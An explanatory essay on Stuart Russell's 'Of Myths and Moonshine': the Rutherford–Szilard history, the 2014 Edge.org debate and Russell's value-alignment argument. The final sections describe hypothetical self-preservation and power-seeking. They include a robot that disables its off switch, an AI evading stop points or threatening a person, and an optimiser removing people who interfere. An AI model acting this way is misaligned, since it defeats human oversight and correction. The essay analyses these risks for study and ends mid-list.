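# Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" and the Rutherford–Szilard analogy

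## What Rutherford said and what Szilard thought of, 1933 to 1942

"Of Myths and Moonshine" is a short essay on the risks of artificial intelligence by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Russell published it in November 2014 on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate one another. He argues that AI research should aim at intelligence provably aligned with human values. He opens with Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, who in September 1933 dismissed the hope of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine", meaning nonsense. A day later, as Russell tells it, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process used in every nuclear reactor and atomic bomb since.

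Russell's story is broadly true, but Rutherford had a particular method in mind, Szilard's idea lacked its most important part, and the date of the idea is less certain than Russell suggests.

### The speech at Leicester

Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933 at the Leicester meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, where British newspapers got much of their science news for the year. Few physicists had more standing. Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, credits him with fundamental work on the structure of matter over more than three decades and with founding important research schools in Manchester and Cambridge. At Leicester he discussed transmutation, turning one element into another by changing its nucleus.

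The public learned of the speech from press reports, which differ. The Times of 12 September reported Rutherford's words in indirect speech, in a passage that the physics blog Backreaction reprinted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011). According to that passage, he said a single reaction might release much more energy than the proton that caused it had supplied, but "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this ...". He called the method "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that people who looked to the transformation of atoms for power were talking moonshine. Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* has a version in direct speech, in which the energy is "a very poor kind of thing". The site credits this version to both The Times and the New York Herald Tribune, but the American paper is the more likely source because the phrase is missing from the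 Times passage on the blog.

The New York Times of the same day reported a more careful statement by Rutherford. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how people received the discovery of fission, quote its front page, where he dismissed as moonshine the claim that anyone could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In New Zealand, where Rutherford was born, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) carried a one-sentence cable under the words "A theory exploded". It reported that experiments had proved the hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine, without limiting this to the methods or knowledge of the time.

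Russell's wording comes from a fourth source, the journal Nature. Its report of the session, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), appeared on 16 September under the initials A. F. The report describes a "timely word of warning" to people who look for sources of power in atomic transmutations, since "such expectations are the merest moonshine". Russell presents this paraphrase by the reporter as Rutherford's own warning and changes a few words without changing the meaning.

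Nobody can now recover Rutherford's exact sentence. The two reports that give the most of his reasoning both include a limit: "in this way" in one, and the means and knowledge then available in the other. The shorter reports omit it. Most likely, Rutherford gave a technical verdict on one method and added a flourish that went further than the verdict.

### Energy in and energy out

The method was to bombard nuclei with protons. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, had built a machine that used a high voltage to accelerate protons into a lithium target. Occasionally a proton entered a lithium nucleus, which then broke into two helium nuclei (alpha particles). These flew apart with a combined energy of about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), whereas burning a molecule of fuel yields a few electronvolts.

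Some newspapers predicted the end of coal. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes the British paper Reynolds's, which announced, on Rutherford's authority, that mankind's electrical power might now grow 160 times. Rutherford had been discouraging such hopes for years. Time's *England's Intelligentsia*, written when he was a knight but not yet a lord, reports that he dismissed the belief that breaking up the atom would supply immense energy.

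His arithmetic at Leicester is easy to reconstruct. Cockcroft and Walton described to the same session an apparatus giving protons of 700 kilovolts, or 0.7 MeV each. A proton that hits therefore returns 17/0.7, or about 24 times what it cost. (At 100 kilovolts the same sum gives 170, which is probably how Reynolds's came by a figure like 160.) But almost every proton misses. The nucleus is a tiny target and it repels the proton, which meanwhile spends its energy on the electrons in the lithium. Badash and colleagues give the success rate from a lecture of Rutherford's in 1936 as one proton in 10<sup>8</sup>. The rate depends on the voltage, so the result is good only to an order of magnitude:

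- energy in, per successful hit: 10<sup>8</sup> × 0.7 MeV = 70,000,000 MeV
- energy out, per successful hit: 17 MeV

The machine returned roughly one four-millionth of the energy the experimenters put into the beam. To break even, they needed one in every 24 protons to hit a nucleus.

The Associated Press asked American scientists for comment, and not all of them agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence, who was building his own accelerators at Berkeley, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and promised to keep trying. H. H. Sheldon of New York University did not believe that physicists had found their last new principle. Others, among them the Columbia physicist I. I. Rabi, sided with Rutherford. Rutherford's supporters were right about accelerators, because better aim could not close a gap of several million, and raising the voltage uses more energy on each miss while a hit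 still releases the same 17 MeV. Sheldon's objection was stronger than Lawrence's because it didn't depend on accelerators.

### Szilard's idea

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left the University of Berlin a few days after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and ended up in London, where he helped to organise support for refugee academics. He had no post or laboratory. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, which follows Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), on 12 September he read the Times report, took Rutherford's dismissal as a challenge, and had his idea while crossing a street near Russell Square the same day.

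Szilard's idea concerned the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered at the Cavendish the year before. Because a neutron has no electric charge, nuclei do not repel it, and it does not lose its energy to electrons as a proton does. It therefore travels through matter until a nucleus absorbs it or it escapes through the surface. Szilard thought that if there were an element whose nucleus gave off two neutrons when it absorbed one, those two could enter two more nuclei and free four, producing a self-sustaining chain reaction.

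Physicists describe such a chain by its multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes. One reaction at the start leads to *k*<sup>n</sup> reactions in the nth generation. If *k* is 0.9, each generation is smaller than the last, and the chain dies out after about ten reactions in total, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction rate stays constant, as in a reactor at steady power, and if *k* is above 1, the rate grows exponentially.

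A kilogram of uranium-235, the isotope later used as bomb fuel, contains about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> nuclei. With *k* = 2, a chain that starts with one nucleus reaches roughly that number after 81 doublings, since 2<sup>81</sup> is about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. In solid metal a generation lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole sequence takes less than a microsecond, and the last ten doublings release more than 99 per cent of the energy. Complete fission of the kilogram would release as much energy as some 20,000 tons of TNT. A real bomb falls short of *k* = 2 and flies apart before it has used up its fuel, but the arithmetic shows why Szilard thought of explosives as well as power stations.

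Rutherford counted the energy used in a hundred million failures against every successful reaction. This objection does not apply to a chain reaction, because the experimenter supplies only the first neutron and the reactions supply the rest.

Sources disagree about when Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rhodes puts the scene on the morning after Rutherford's speech, the American Nuclear Society's summary of Rhodes puts it in the afternoon, and the Jewish Virtual Library's *Leo Szilard* gives October 1933. The place is also uncertain. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* names the corner of Southampton Row and High Holborn, some way south of Russell Square, but adds that the exact crossing remains unknown.

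Badash and colleagues give an order of events that is hard to fit into a single day. In their account, the moonshine remark bothered Szilard enough that he went to Cambridge and proposed to Rutherford a chain reaction of charged particles. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and each proton would split lithium into two alpha particles. In principle, this would double the number of alpha particles with every round. But only one proton in 10<sup>8</sup> succeeded, so *k* could be no better than a few hundred-millionths, and Rutherford, who knew the odds, was exasperated. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office", Szilard told his friend Edward Teller. Badash and colleagues think the rebuff may have turned him from charged particles to neutrons. If so, Szilard had his idea at the street crossing after the trip to Cambridge, and the interval between Rutherford's remark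 and the idea was weeks or more, rather than the hours Russell gives. It cannot have been longer than six months, because Szilard applied for a patent on 12 March 1934.

### The patent of 1934

Szilard separated the material on chain reactions from that first application and refiled it in the summer of 1934 under the title "Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements". He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and the Patent Office did not publish it until 1949. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, examined the text and was much more skeptical of it than popular histories, which often treat it as a patent on the atomic bomb.

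Szilard knew of no element that could serve as fuel by emitting two neutrons for each one it absorbed, so he filled the gap with conjecture. His main example is a two-step chain that depends on a hypothetical particle made of two neutrons. Carbon-12 absorbs the double neutron and emits a single one, then beryllium-9 absorbs the single neutron and emits a double one. Each step produces only one particle, so *k* is at best 1, and any loss stops the chain. The pair of reactions would release about 3.3 MeV, roughly a sixtieth of the energy from one uranium fission. Szilard also considered a true doubling, in which a neutron enters beryllium and two ordinary neutrons come out, but by modern mass values that reaction consumes 1.67 MeV. The rest of the patent covers the heat exchanger and turbine that he would attach to the reacting substance once one was found. In Wellerstein's view, this is not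 a bomb and is scarcely a reactor, and a physicist in 1934 could reasonably have thought Szilard something of a crank.

One of Wellerstein's readers, a student of Szilard's papers who signs himself Gene, disputed nearly all of this. He argued that the idea of multiple neutrons was not eccentric, since Rutherford himself had suggested them in 1920. The beryllium reaction appeared to give a net release of energy because the atomic masses then in print were wrong. Good patents are deliberately broad, so what reads as confusion may be a matter of drafting. Szilard also named uranium among his candidates, and he understood critical size. A larger lump produces more neutrons in its bulk for each one it loses through its surface, so beyond a certain thickness the chain reaction runs away. Szilard wrote that he could then produce an explosion, which Gene reads as a description of a bomb.

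Wellerstein replied that this picks out the correct guesses from many incorrect ones. Szilard listed uranium because it emits alpha particles, which doesn't indicate that a nucleus will split, and he expected neutrons to make it radioactive, not split it.

Gene has the stronger argument on critical size, which applies to any fuel, but Szilard's conduct supports Wellerstein on the fuel. Szilard had realized in 1933 that power and bombs would be possible if a suitable element existed. He hoped to use beryllium and later indium. In the last days of 1938, with indium ruled out, he was ready to give up on finding such an element and wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent.

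### Did Rutherford mean it?

Szilard wanted secrecy because he feared a weapon. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford shared this fear and so played down the prospect of atomic energy. In *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine": What did Rutherford Really Mean?*, which Backreaction quotes, Jenkin proposes that Rutherford's later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a new war with a new and devastating weapon. On this view, Rutherford knew that neutrons might release the energy and preferred that others not dwell on it.

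Rutherford could well have been hiding something when he dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in the newspapers, since he had told a defence official something different. In 1916, during the First World War, he told a public meeting that a pound of matter held as much energy as a hundred million pounds of coal, and that he hoped nobody would learn to release it until mankind could live in peace. Around 1930, at a Royal Society reception, he suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. The writer Ronald Clark, who checked the story with Hankey, brought it into print.

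Other evidence, most of it from Badash and colleagues, suggests that Rutherford was not concealing his views. In January 1922 he wrote to his old friend the chemist Arthur Smithells that if atomic disintegration on a large scale were possible, it would have happened long ago on so old a planet, and that "I sleep quite soundly at nights". He had no public to mislead in a private letter, though he wrote it ten years before the discovery of the neutron. His lecture of January 1936, later printed in Nature, is harder for Jenkin to explain. In it Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened "new possibilities" for energy, if only someone could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy. Someone with a policy of concealment would hardly have published such an exact description of what was still needed.

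Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes Rutherford's position in the 1930s in much the same terms: plenty of neutrons would mean plenty of energy, but he knew of no such source, so the outlook did not seem "very promising". The evidence at the time supported that view, which explains the moonshine remark without a hidden motive, though Rutherford may have been glad of the conclusion. He died in October 1937, fourteen months before the discovery that overturned it.

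### From fission to the first reactor

Physicists continued to disagree in the meantime. Lev Landau, a Soviet theorist, remarked in 1934 that if somebody found a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons, "one is all set". He had evidently reached the same idea as Szilard independently. Frédéric Joliot-Curie looked forward to nuclear chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. Early in 1936, Niels Bohr thought the goal was getting further away as knowledge advanced.

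From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been firing neutrons at uranium, the element Szilard needed, and finding a confusing mix of new radioactive substances, which they and others took for elements heavier than uranium. In Berlin in December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that one of the products was barium, whose atoms weigh little more than half as much as uranium's. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the neutron sets the uranium nucleus wobbling like a drop of liquid until it stretches, narrows in the middle and breaks in two, releasing about 200 MeV by their estimate. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Meitner and Frisch called the process fission.

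Szilard, now in New York, cabled London to disregard his letter about the patent.

Fission supplied the energy Szilard needed, but a chain reaction also required the splitting nucleus to release neutrons. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn tested for these at Columbia University by exposing uranium to slow neutrons and looking for fast ones, which could only have come from the uranium. Flashes on their screen showed that fast neutrons were present. Russell writes that Szilard demonstrated a neutron-induced fission reaction in uranium that day, which credits him with the wrong result. Frisch had produced physical evidence of such a reaction on 13 January, and a Columbia team had done so on 25 January. Szilard and Zinn had found that uranium met the second condition Szilard set in 1933, that the nucleus emit more than one neutron for each one it absorbed. Russell begins his essay with Szilard's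 line that he had little doubt that night that the world was headed for grief. Measurements in Paris and New York that spring put the yield at 2 or 3.5 neutrons per fission; the true average is about 2.5.

*k* is lower than the yield of 2.5 because not every neutron causes another fission. Frisch at first thought a chain reaction impossible, reasoning that otherwise the world's uranium deposits would no longer exist. Bohr found part of the explanation in February 1939, when he realized that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The other 99.3 per cent, uranium-238, mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Fermi, who had also fled to New York, still set out to start a chain reaction in natural uranium, and Szilard contributed to the design. They embedded the uranium in graphite, which slows neutrons to speeds at which uranium-235 captures them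 readily and uranium-238 captures fewer. Impurities also absorb neutrons, so the group needed purer graphite and uranium than anyone had made before.

On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Fermi's pile of graphite and uranium sustained a chain reaction. Its *k* was about 1.0006, and because a small share of the neutrons from fission emerge after a delay, the intensity doubled only about every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control it by hand. This was almost nine years and three months after Rutherford's speech in Leicester. It took more than five of those years for anybody to recognise a reaction that could sustain the chain, and four years passed between Hahn and Strassmann's detection of barium and the working pile.

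The American Nuclear Society's claim that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it is true only of the full-sized pile. Beryllium and indium had already turned out to be false leads, and Fermi's team had then built dozens of experimental piles at Columbia and Chicago to measure how far the neutron multiplication factor still fell short of 1.

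## The Edge.org debate of November 2014 and Russell's reply

In the summer of 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what could happen once machines far exceed human ability across nearly all tasks. Brundage (2015) noted in a review that earlier work on the subject had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists. Bostrom's book reached a larger audience. In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it in a tweet that called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (reprinted in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, 2018). Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) reported his next warning, in October. The physicist Stephen Hawking had voiced similar fears.

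Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, thought these warnings were misguided. That November he visited John Brockman, the editor of Edge.org, and talked for an hour without interruption. Brockman published the talk as *The Myth Of AI* (2014), on a page dated 14 November, and asked for comments of up to 500 words on it or on the broader subject. The page lists eighteen contributors.

Elon Musk was briefly a nineteenth contributor. His comment put the risk of something "seriously dangerous" happening within five years, or "10 years at most". The comment soon disappeared from the page, and SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* explains that he had meant it to be private.

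### Lanier's argument

Lanier likes the technology. He was chief scientist of the company whose purchase brought Google into face recognition, and he thinks it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning. But he objects to the story that such programs are the beginnings of a new form of life that will surpass and perhaps destroy us. He sees this story as religion in technical language, with an end of days (the "singularity") and a supremely powerful being whom people should hold in awe.

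Lanier thinks the myth does practical harm. Researchers promise too much, disappoint their backers and lose their funding, a cycle known as an "AI winter". People also defer to recommendations from dating sites or online shops because they believe an intelligence produced them. He points out that nobody can check how good these recommendations are, because the programs learn from people whose choices were influenced by earlier recommendations, and there is no uninfluenced group to compare them with. A company therefore can't tell whether its system measures what people like or what they can be persuaded to choose.

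Lanier's main example is automatic translation. For three decades researchers tried and failed to find a compact algorithm that could translate using two dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching new text, phrase by phrase, with a huge stock of human translations. Because slang and current events change, the stock needs new examples every day. Companies gather them from millions of translators who don't know about it and aren't paid, while the translators' earnings fall. Lanier rejects the comparison with makers of buggy whips, because nobody needed buggy whips any more, whereas the translation service would stop working without the translators. He argues that presenting the service as a freestanding intelligence hides their contribution, and compares this to the way a priesthood once grew rich from work that people did for a god.

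Lanier then turns to whether AI might destroy civilization. He imagines a cheap assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3-D printer. Teenagers or terrorists might print swarms of them and kill people at random, or an AI system might do the same. Lanier sees no important difference between the two cases. He argues that the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that society has to find a way to stop killer drones from spreading whether or not AI ever exists. He calls worrying about the algorithm "a massive misdirection".

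The policy advice is sound for drones, but the argument fails for superintelligence because Lanier stipulates that the AI does only what the teenagers could do. Bostrom was concerned about a controller that could do much more with the same equipment. Luke Muehlhauser made this objection in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, a post of 18 November for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he then led. He compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence.

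### The other contributors

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave the longest estimate. His article *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published on Robohub on 11 November, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that deep learning could label a picture of a cat without any grasp of what a cat is, and that it did not make a machine want anything. A Roomba circles over a patch of floor for as long as its sensor picks up the sound of dirt, but it does not know that humans or houses exist. Brooks did not think faster computers alone would be enough. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, and that took new mathematics as well as computing power. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI "with the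 intentionality of a lizard" might arrive in thirty years.

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, supplied the phrase "miracle of understanding", which Russell took up in his reply. In March 2025 Myhrvold still thought AI needed more miracles, telling an audience that it could not yet create a new abstract concept and reason about it. Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025) reports that he had at various times put the number still needed at three to five. According to The AI Economy's *Microsoft’s First CTO Says AI Is ‘Three to Five Miracles’ Away* (2025), he said they might come tomorrow or take another ten years.

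Others attacked the reasons people gave for worrying. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that "all they seem to offer is a prediction based on Moore's law", the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The psychologist Steven Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the wish to dominate comes from natural selection in one species of primate. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker added that progress was slow enough to give engineers plenty of time to design safeguards.

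Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made a similar case and reposted it on his blog, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. Researchers had told him that the inputs to AI, such as processors and data, were growing exponentially, but nobody could show the same for intelligence, which has no agreed measure. He concluded that there were decades to correct mistakes. "This is an engineering problem", he wrote, and as far as he could tell no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. Muehlhauser answered with the example of Knight Capital, a firm whose own trading algorithms nearly bankrupted it faster than any human could react. Knight's losses disprove Kelly's claim about regretted decisions, but they don't show that mistakes can't be corrected, since people can rewrite a trading program afterwards. Correction fails only if an AI resists it, which Kelly considered one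 possibility among many and Russell considered likely in any sufficiently capable system.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, held a view closer to Bostrom's. She called for a slow inquiry by ethicists, jurists, computer scientists and philosophers into what smart machines should and should not do.

### What Russell infers from the moonshine story

Russell almost certainly published *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) after 18 November and before the end of the month, by which time readers were sharing copies. The date usually given, 14 November, is that of Lanier's page. Muehlhauser's post of 18 November ends with an update noting that Russell "has now added" a reply. Russell had also read the other comments, since he answers Brooks, borrows from Myhrvold and complains about "many of the contributors", and his reply is seventeenth on the list of eighteen.

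His argument from the events of 1933 runs as follows:

1. Szilard had his idea a day after Rutherford dismissed atomic power.
2. The wait between an expert's "impossible" and the decisive idea can therefore be hours, where Brooks expects centuries.
3. None of this proves that AI will end the world.
4. Nobody needs a proof, however. A convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" is enough.
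5. Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had written on the drives of advanced systems, have made substantial arguments of this kind, which many contributors ignored.

The second step compares two different intervals. Brooks was estimating the time until somebody builds a working system, whereas Russell counts only the time until somebody has the idea. The interval comparable to Brooks's, from Rutherford's speech to the first reactor, is about nine years. That is still far short of centuries, so Russell's point holds even if Szilard took several months to have his idea.

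A larger difficulty is that none of the sceptics in this debate thought human-level machine intelligence impossible in principle, as Rick Searle observed in a review of the dispute on his blog Utopia or Dystopia on 30 November. Searle cites a Vanity Fair article according to which Lanier expected humanlike machines by around 2100. The moonshine story therefore counts only against Brooks's estimate that they would take centuries. Brooks had already undercut that estimate in the same essay by calling the time scale "a completely open question" and citing a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than laymen.

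One example also doesn't show how often such surprises happen. Brooks has since used the history of transmutation to draw the opposite lesson. In an interview quoted in *Best thing I read this week* (2025), he said that Newton's alchemy was doomed because nobody yet knew about the nucleus, and that human-level AI "could be 300 years away" for a similar reason. Newton would have had to wait more than two centuries for that knowledge, but this does not contradict Russell, who wrote only that the gap "may sometimes" be short.

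### How small a possibility is enough?

Russell's argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and a rough calculation of expected loss shows what that step commits him to. Suppose that a research programme on AI safety costs $100 million and would cut the probability of a catastrophe, *p*, by a tenth. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2014, and that each life is valued at $10 million.

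- loss in a catastrophe: 7 × 10<sup>9</sup> × $10<sup>7</sup> = $7 × 10<sup>16</sup>
- expected benefit of the programme: 0.1 × *p* × $7 × 10<sup>16</sup> = *p* × $7 × 10<sup>15</sup>
- break-even probability: 10<sup>8</sup> / (7 × 10<sup>15</sup>), or about one in 70 million

If *p* is one in a thousand, the programme is worth 70,000 times its cost. Counting future generations would lower the break-even probability much further, while a more expensive response would raise it. If a halt to AI research cost $10 trillion in lost benefits and removed the danger completely, the break-even probability would be about one in 7,000. The threshold for "more than infinitesimal" therefore depends on the cost of the response, and Russell's version is plausible partly because he asks for so little. He wants the field to change its goals, and he writes that no one in it is calling for the regulation of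 basic research.

The obvious objection is that any doom story would pass the same test, since nobody can tell a probability of one in 70 million from one in 70 billion. Russell himself mentions gray goo (self-copying nanomachines that consume everything) and strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves). Pinker later complained that disaster scenarios are "cheap to play out" in the imagination. The philosopher Don Howard argues in *Apocalyptomania* that if people assign infinite negative value to extinction, even the slightest probability of it outweighs every possible benefit.

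Howard is right about infinite losses, but Russell's argument doesn't require an infinite loss. With the finite loss above, a probability of one in a trillion makes the programme worth $7,000, so nobody should pay $100 million for it. Russell also guards against this objection by specifying a "convincing" argument. He grants that people have made many unconvincing arguments for alarm, including "blunt applications of Moore's law" and "the spontaneous emergence of consciousness and evil intent". Smolin had attacked the first and Pinker something close to the second, so Russell agrees with both on these points but objects that they stopped there.

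This only partly answers the objection, because Russell gives no test of when an argument is convincing, and a believer in gray goo would say that his own argument is. A serious argument differs by offering a mechanism that others can examine. Russell goes on to offer one, in which machines pursue badly specified objectives. If that mechanism is sound, the probability is probably not tiny and the low threshold hardly matters. The story about Rutherford cannot make up for an unsound mechanism.

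### What Russell leaves unanswered

Russell never mentions Lanier by name. He answers the point about actuators, though he doesn't present his answer as a reply. He writes that a highly capable decision maker could reach "billions of screens and most of our infrastructure" through the Internet. Such a system would already have actuators, and a ban on killer drones would not remove them.

Russell doesn't discuss Lanier's complaints about unpaid translators, recommendations that nobody can check, or companies that profit from the myth. He had little room, since his reply was about 650 words and already over Brockman's limit. These complaints don't conflict with his argument, because companies can underpay translators today and somebody can still build a dangerous system later. But another of Lanier's objections does bear on Russell's case. Russell writes that AI research "has been accelerating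 rapidly", and Lanier had argued that you can't infer the time of arrival from acceleration when the distance is unknown. To answer this, Russell needed only to point out that an unknown distance could also be short.

### First reactions

On the science site io9, Gizmodo's *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself* called Lanier's talk provocative but insisted that there was nothing "fake" about AI as an existential risk. Muehlhauser, who gave the fullest response, objected to the caricature of power-hungry machines and denied that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI within about twenty years. He pointed to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. He and Bostrom put more weight on later years than the scientists did.

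His figures probably come from the survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its respondents put the chance that the development would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. This estimate is opinion, and such answers depend heavily on the question asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. Still, one in three is so far above one in 70 million that anyone who trusts the experts even slightly can leave infinitesimal probabilities out of the argument.

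Muehlhauser left them out. He wanted research to begin early because he expected the safety problem to take several decades of preparation, perhaps as long as developing AI itself. This argument does not depend on a sudden breakthrough like Szilard's, and it holds even if most experts are right about when AI will arrive.

Searle sided largely with Lanier. He thought the sceptics were really writing about the present, in which companies pass off captured human work as machine intelligence and wealth collects at the top. He saw ample time to prepare for the more distant danger. Bostrom had reported that experts gave a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by some date between 2075 and 2090, and Searle averaged the two years to 2083, which was 69 years away. But the experts were nearly certain that the machines would already exist by then. The medians in Muehlhauser's post put the chance of their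 arrival at 50 per cent within 36 years and 10 per cent within ten.

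## The essay's case for value alignment and what became of it

Russell argues that a machine can cause harm by making very good decisions in pursuit of a slightly wrong objective, even if it never becomes conscious or turns against anyone. He measures the quality of a decision by its expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The machine chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The human designer supplies the utility function that scores the outcomes, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the designer chose it well.

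Russell sees two problems with building machines to maximize a utility function. First, the function may not match what people actually value, which is at best hard to state precisely. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals.

### The off switch

Suppose a delivery robot scores 1 if a parcel arrives and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody switches it off on the way, and disabling the switch would take time and lower its chance of success by one percentage point.

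- expected score if it leaves the switch alone: 0.90
- expected score if it disables the switch: 0.99

The robot disables the switch, although its utility function contains no term for survival.

When the essay circulated online in November 2014, one reader asked why programmers couldn't build in "hard stops", points at which an AI has to pause and ask for further instructions. Another replied that an AI aware of the stops could avoid triggering them, or threaten a person into giving the instruction it wanted. A third pointed out that asking for instructions helps only if the AI wants to follow them as the person intended, which is the original problem. Someone then objected that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand ordinary language, and that a motive to interpret instructions correctly would be easier to program than all of human values. The reply was that an AI could understand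 what people mean without caring about it.

The objector was right about understanding. Language models now interpret ordinary instructions well, and nobody had to write out human values for them first. But understanding what people want is still different from caring about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that an AI may recognise what people really want and still follow the objective they gave it. Rodney Brooks had argued that a program smart enough to subvert society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the machine may well be aware of the trouble, but that problems its objective omits are "none of its concern".

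The incentive to resist shutdown varies with a system's design. If disabling the switch lowered the delivery robot's chance of success by more than ten percentage points, it would leave the switch alone. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, suggested studying goals of limited scope, systems that heavily discount the distant future, and "corrigible" systems, which do not try to avoid shutdown or changes to their goals. AI researchers are less convinced of this part of the argument than of the rest. Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. More than 82 per cent thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent put below an even chance.

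### The variables an objective leaves out

Russell's most technical claim is that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

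In a small example, a machine divides 12 units of some resource among *a*, *b* and *c*. People value *a* × *b* × *c*, but the designer forgot *c*, so the machine maximises the proxy objective *a* × *b*.

| Units given to a, b, c | Proxy: a × b | True value: a × b × c |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 36 | 0 |

The proxy does not depend on *c*, so every unit that the machine moves from *c* to *a* or *b* raises it, and it reaches its maximum only when *c* is zero. No malice is involved. For the first two steps the true value rises along with the proxy, so anyone who tested the machine only that far would conclude that the proxy worked.

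The harm depends on *a*, *b* and *c* competing for the same 12 units. If *c* had its own supply of 4 units, the machine would divide the other 8 equally between *a* and *b*, and people would get the best possible result, 64. The effect also weakens when *c* helps the machine achieve its objective. For example, a system that maximises a factory's output has a reason to keep the workers healthy, but only as far as their health raises output.

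A modest target may help too. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes Russell's sentence and notes that it isn't obviously true when an objective calls only for ordinary values. An AI that maximises the number of widgets would gain from taking over the world, while one that aims for 15 might simply run the factory well. The problem can return, however, because output varies. Suppose the AI's score is −(*v* − 15)<sup>2</sup>, where *v* is the number of widgets:

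- expected score = −(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)<sup>2</sup>

Once the average is 15, the AI can improve its score only by reducing the variance, for example by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere.

This incentive is real but much weaker. If the variance is 4, perfect control adds at most 4 points, and a small penalty for side effects could cancel the gain. In the post's example, the AI that takes over the world makes 10<sup>60</sup> widgets, which no ordinary penalty would outweigh.

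### From the example to a theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the claim into a theorem. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has *L* attributes that people care about, and more of any one of them is better.
- Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another.
- The designer's proxy mentions only *J* of the *L* attributes.
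- The machine keeps raising the proxy as far as the resources allow.
- Each attribute has a lower limit.

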